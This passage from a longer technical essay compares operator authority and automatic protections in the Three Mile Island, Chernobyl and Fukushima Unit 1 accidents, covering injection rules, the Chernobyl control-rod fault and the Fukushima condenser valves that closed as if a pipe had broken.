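- Cold water puts stress on the thick steel of the reactor vessel, especially if the pumps also keep the pressure high. Years of neutron radiation make the steel more brittle, and no emergency system is designed to cope with a vessel that breaks open.
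- If a tube inside a steam generator leaks, the operators need to lower the reactor's pressure. Continued injection would keep forcing radioactive water through the leak.

This kind of stress on the vessel had occurred in March 1978 at Rancho Seco, a similar plant in California. A worker dropped a light bulb into an instrument panel and caused a short circuit. Several instruments failed, and the reactor's water cooled by about 300 °F in little more than an hour while injection kept it at high pressure. The vessel was nearly new and survived, but an older one might have cracked.

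### The rule for stopping injection

Eight days after the accident, the NRC told owners of plants made by Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island reactor, to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety systems. If low pressure had started the high-pressure injection, operators could stop it only in one of two situations:

1. Both low-pressure injection pumps had each been delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes.
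2. The high-pressure injection had been running for 20 minutes, and the water in all the main coolant pipes was at least 50 °F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If the 50-degree margin disappeared after the operators stopped the injection, they had to restart it. For the first 20 minutes, the rule banned stopping the injection outright, but the operators could still physically switch the pumps off. After that, the rule let them use their judgment only if the temperature and pressure supported it.

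Subcooling is how far the water's temperature is below its boiling point. Unlike the water level in the pressurizer, it shows whether steam may be forming elsewhere in the system. The operators at Three Mile Island could have calculated it from readings they already had. Six minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped to 1,350 pounds per square inch, at which water boils at about 584 °F. The water was at 584 °F, so the subcooling was zero. It was still close to zero between 20 and 60 minutes into the accident. Under the new rule, the operators would have had to keep the pumps running for the whole first hour.

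In its version of the rule for other makes of reactor, the NRC also told operators to limit how long they injected water, and how far they cooled the reactor's water beyond 50 degrees below boiling, according to what the vessel could withstand.

The same bulletin also shows the danger of making an instruction permanent too early. Turning off the main coolant pumps had contributed to the fuel damage, because steam in the pipes then kept the water from circulating on its own. In April 1979 the NRC therefore told operators to keep at least one pump running in each loop after injection started. In July it told them to turn off all the pumps if low pressure had started the injection. Further analysis had shown that running pumps could increase the loss of water through a small break and leave too little to cover the core if the pumps stopped later. If engineers had built the April instruction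 into an automatic system that operators could not override, they would have had to rebuild it three months later.

### The protections blocked at Chernobyl

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons so that they can sustain the chain reaction, and water boils in separate tubes around the fuel. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when more of the water boils, the chain reaction can speed up and produce more heat and more steam. A reactor that behaves this way has a positive void coefficient, where "void" means a steam bubble.

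On April 25 and 26, 1986, the staff at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The regional grid controller asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor stayed at half power for about 11 hours. Shortly after midnight, the reactor's power fell almost to zero during a change of control systems, and the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned minimum of 700.

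Meanwhile, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel, so the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running. They started the test at 1:23:04 a.m. and pressed the shutdown button 36 seconds later. The reactor exploded within seconds. About 30 workers and firefighters died over the following months.

Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the main cause of the Chernobyl accident was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this in its first report, INSAG-1. It revised that judgment in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. By then it had the findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which the IAEA printed as an annex to the report.

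| Protection | What the staff had done | Judgment in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it for the test, with the chief engineer's approval | Did not affect the accident |
| Reactor trip when both turbines stop | Blocked it, as the procedures required at low power | Might have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier |
| Reactor trip on low water in the steam drums | Left it at the setting of −1,100 mm instead of −600 mm | Did not affect the accident; the lower setting still worked |
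| Turbine trip on low steam pressure | Lowered the setting from 55 to 50 kg/cm², as the procedures allowed | Protected the turbine, not the reactor |

The staff never disabled the trips on high power or on a rapid rise in power.

The biggest change concerned the turbine trip, which INSAG-1 had claimed "would have saved the reactor". By 1992 the advisory group thought this was probably wrong, because the trip would have dropped the same rods into a core in nearly the same condition. The group still criticized the staff for treating protection lightly, for example by running the reactor for 11 hours without emergency cooling. But blocking the protections does not appear to have caused the explosion.

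The most important limit at Chernobyl, the minimum operating reactivity margin, was not enforced automatically. The margin roughly measures how much control the operators have in reserve, expressed as the equivalent number of control rods still in the core. The procedures required at least 15, and engineers later calculated that the margin was 8 just before the test. When the margin fell too low, the reactor did not trip and no alarm sounded. A computer about 50 meters from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin.

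The operators knew about the limit and broke it, but they thought it was meant to help them keep the power even across a very large core. They had not learned from their manuals or the designers that the emergency shutdown might not work below the limit.

### How the shutdown button added reactivity

Each main control rod had a long neutron absorber with a graphite section, called a displacer, hanging below it. When the absorber was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The designers added the displacer to keep water out of the space the absorber left, so that moving the rod would have a larger effect.

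Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from a steady state. When it is positive, the power rises. According to the IAEA's account, the button probably made it positive in the following way:

1. The rods started down from the top at about 0.4 meters a second. Nearly all of them were fully withdrawn, so nearly all of them moved together.
2. The absorbers entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the water and sped the reaction up. At that speed, a displacer takes about three seconds to push out its 1.25 meters of water.
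3. Xenon was concentrated in the middle of the core, so the top and bottom halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. The slowdown at the top therefore did little to restrain the bottom.
4. The water entering the core was only about 3 °C below boiling. The extra heat turned it to steam, which added more reactivity.
5. Fuel broke apart and burst some of its tubes. The space around the core could withstand the bursting of only about two tubes at once. The pressure lifted the 2,000-ton cover, broke the remaining tubes and jammed the rods about halfway down.

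The recorded times fit this account. The operator pressed the button at 1:23:40, and alarms for high and rapidly rising power went off three seconds later. A pressure alarm at 1:23:49 indicated that a tube had burst. Rods moving at 0.4 meters a second travel 3.6 meters in nine seconds, or about half the height of the core.

Calculations made after the accident show that the effect depended strongly on the margin. With a margin of 30 rods, the shutdown quickly reduces reactivity by a large amount. With 15, it still reduces reactivity, but only weakly for the first six seconds. With 7, it increases reactivity for the first eight seconds.

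The result was also very sensitive to the initial power distribution. In one set of calculations, varying that distribution by up to 20% changed the peak from 31 to 64 times the starting power. Even the lower peak is about 6,200 megawatts, nearly twice the reactor's full power, and most of that power would have been in the lower part of the core.

### Designers, operators and what remains uncertain

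Some designers already knew about the problem. Engineers had measured the effect in 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and another RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design organization told the other plants that it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit or changed the rods. According to the IAEA, people widely believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

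The emergency system was also slow, taking 18 seconds to insert the control rods fully. For most faults, the designers had planned a controlled reduction in power instead of a complete shutdown, because a large station was too important to the grid. The US standard, by contrast, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started.

INSAG-7 still faulted the operators. It called their improvised changes to the test the "most reprehensible" of their actions, and said that the rods' position would have compromised the shutdown even without the design fault. The IAEA summarizes the revision as a shift in emphasis from the operating staff to faulty control rods and safety systems.

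It is still uncertain whether the button started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International describes a rival view, that the slowing pumps had already caused boiling at the bottom of the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed this in the same publication, writing that the flow had fallen by only 10% and that the automatic regulator had kept the power steady. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but Shteynberg's commission also found no sign of a surge before the operator pressed the button. It could not establish why the operator pressed it. Shteynberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that the designers had refused to give the commission the data recorded by the reactor's control devices. The IAEA's advisers considered the question of what started the surge secondary because the dangerous rods could have caused the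 accident in either case.

An automatic trip on low reactivity margin might have prevented the Chernobyl accident, but only if it had acted early enough. On the morning of April 25, the margin fell to about 13 rods while the reactor was at half power. A trip set at 26 or 30 rods would have shut the reactor down before then, while the rods still worked properly. A trip set at 8 rods could itself have caused the explosion, given the state of the core on the night of the accident.

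After the accident, engineers redesigned the rods, shortened their insertion time to 12 seconds and added 24 fast rods that could shut down the reaction in less than 2.5 seconds. They also installed more fixed absorbers, which reduced the void coefficient, and put a display of the margin in the control room. Operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection. The keys are a sensible obstacle to a casual override, but they would not have helped in 1986, when the design of the rods was a bigger problem than the ease of bypassing the protection.

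### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Unit 1

When an earthquake struck northeastern Japan at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The shaking also cut off the site's outside power, so the plant switched to its diesel generators. Unit 1's isolation condenser started six minutes after the earthquake.

An isolation condenser is a set of tubes in a tank of water, mounted higher than the reactor. Steam rises from the reactor into the tubes, condenses, and flows back down as water. The tank's water boils off into the air and carries the heat away. Gravity moves the water, so the condenser can work without the alternating current that runs large pumps, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But its valves need electricity to open or close.

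Unit 1 had two such condensers, which together lowered the reactor's pressure from about 7 to 4.5 megapascals in about 11 minutes. The boiling point of water drops by nearly 30 °C over that range, which corresponds to a cooling rate of about 150 °C an hour. The operating procedures allowed 55 °C an hour, to limit stress on the reactor vessel. The operators therefore closed a valve on each condenser. Over the next half hour they used only one condenser, opening its valve three times for about two minutes each time.

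This was a reasonable way to run the system. The reactor had shut down, the diesel generators were working, and the operators could restart the condenser at any time. They closed the valve for the last time at about 3:34 p.m. Within minutes, the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the diesel generators and the batteries that powered Unit 1's controls.

### A fail-safe valve that removed cooling

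The condenser's pipes carried steam and water from the reactor to a tank outside the containment, the strong enclosure meant to hold in radioactive material. If a pipe broke, steam would escape outside the containment and the reactor would lose water. Detectors therefore measured the flow in the pipes and closed the isolation valves on both sides of the containment wall if the flow was high enough to suggest a break.

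The designers also chose to treat a loss of power to the detectors as a possible break, so the logic would signal the valves to close. This follows the same fail-safe principle as the trip breakers at Salem, which open when their coils lose voltage.

The valves had electric motors and stayed where they were without electricity, so their final position depended on the order in which the power supplies failed. The logic ran on battery power. When it lost that power, the valves inside the containment, whose motors used alternating current, could keep moving until their own supply failed too. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

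Modern Power Systems reports that the plant's owner, TEPCO, also concluded that the condenser had essentially worked after the earthquake and stopped after the tsunami. TEPCO attributed the failure partly to the valves and thought a buildup of hydrogen might have contributed.

The closed valves cut off cooling while the reactor still needed it. Unit 1 produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power and, by the decay-heat formula, was still giving off about 15 megawatts when the tsunami arrived. That is enough to boil away about 10 kilograms of the reactor's hot water every second. The unit's high-pressure injection system could run without alternating current, but its controls needed battery power, so the operators could not use it to replace the water. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes the condenser's valves as "fail-dangerous" in this situation.

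### Choosing which way to fail

Closing the valves was the safe choice for a broken pipe and the dangerous choice for a power cut that disabled all other cooling. Designers can compare the two risks. Let *a* be the chance that a pipe has broken when the logic loses power, and *B* the harm from leaving the broken pipe open. Let *c* be the chance that the condenser is the only cooling left, and *H* the harm from losing it. Closing the valves is better if

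*a* × *B* > *c* × *H*.

Suppose that *B* and *H* are equal and a fuse blows on an ordinary day. Using invented figures, the chance of a broken pipe might be 1 in 10,000, and the chance that all cooling except the condenser has failed might be 1 in a million. Closing the valves is then 100 times safer than leaving them open. Now suppose an earthquake and a flood have disabled the whole plant. The earthquake might raise the chance of a broken pipe to 1 in 100, but the chance that the condenser is the only cooling left is close to 1. Leaving the valves open is then about 100 times safer.

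A detector that loses power cannot distinguish between these situations. Blown fuses are much more common than floods, so closing may have looked like the right choice when the designers considered one fault at a time. But closing does far more harm when a flood has disabled every other cooling system, and that harm can outweigh the benefit in all the ordinary cases combined.

Designers could instead have made the valves stay in position when the logic lost power. At Unit 1, this would not have restored cooling by itself, because the operators had already closed one valve on each condenser. But those valves were outside the containment, where a worker might have been able to open them by hand, which was impossible for the valves inside. Only a design that actively opened the valves would have kept the condenser running without manual action, and it would have needed a reliable source of power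 or stored energy. It would also have stressed the vessel by cooling the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, but that is a much less serious problem than a melting core.

The NRC had touched on this conflict after Three Mile Island, where the containment did not close off automatically when injection started. A pump started automatically and moved radioactive water into another building, which became the main source of the release of radioactive gas. The NRC then told plant owners to close off pipes through the containment automatically when safety injection starts, but only those "whose isolation does not degrade core cooling capability". This wording would exclude the condenser's pipes at Unit 1, although the NRC wrote it for different reactors in another country.

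Designers rarely have to choose between conflicting safety needs with control rods, but the same pipe may need to be open to cool the fuel and closed to contain a leak.

### Whether a stricter limit on operators would have helped

Of the three accidents, only Three Mile Island gives strong support to restricting what operators may stop.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
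| Automatic or emergency action | Injected water, correctly | Inserted rods that first added reactivity | Closed valves as if a pipe had broken |
| What the operators did | Cut the injection | Withdrew too many rods, then pressed the button | Closed valves to limit the cooling rate |
| If they could not have interfered | Core probably undamaged | Turbine trip might have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds sooner | Isolation logic would still have closed the valves |

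The Chernobyl column covers only the blocked protections, not a hard limit on withdrawing rods. Such a limit would probably have prevented the explosion by keeping the reactor out of a state in which its shutdown system was dangerous.

Giving the operators more authority would not have been enough at Chernobyl or Fukushima either. The Chernobyl operators could start a shutdown at any time, but had no safe way to carry it out quickly. At Fukushima Unit 1, the operators could reopen the condenser's valves until the flood cut off the electricity needed to move them.

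All three crews also lacked a reliable reading of the condition that mattered most. At Three Mile Island this was the amount of water in the reactor, and at Chernobyl it was the margin at which the rods stopped working. At Fukushima, the flood closed the condenser's valves and knocked out the lights that showed their positions, so the operators could not tell whether this fail-safe system had failed open or closed.
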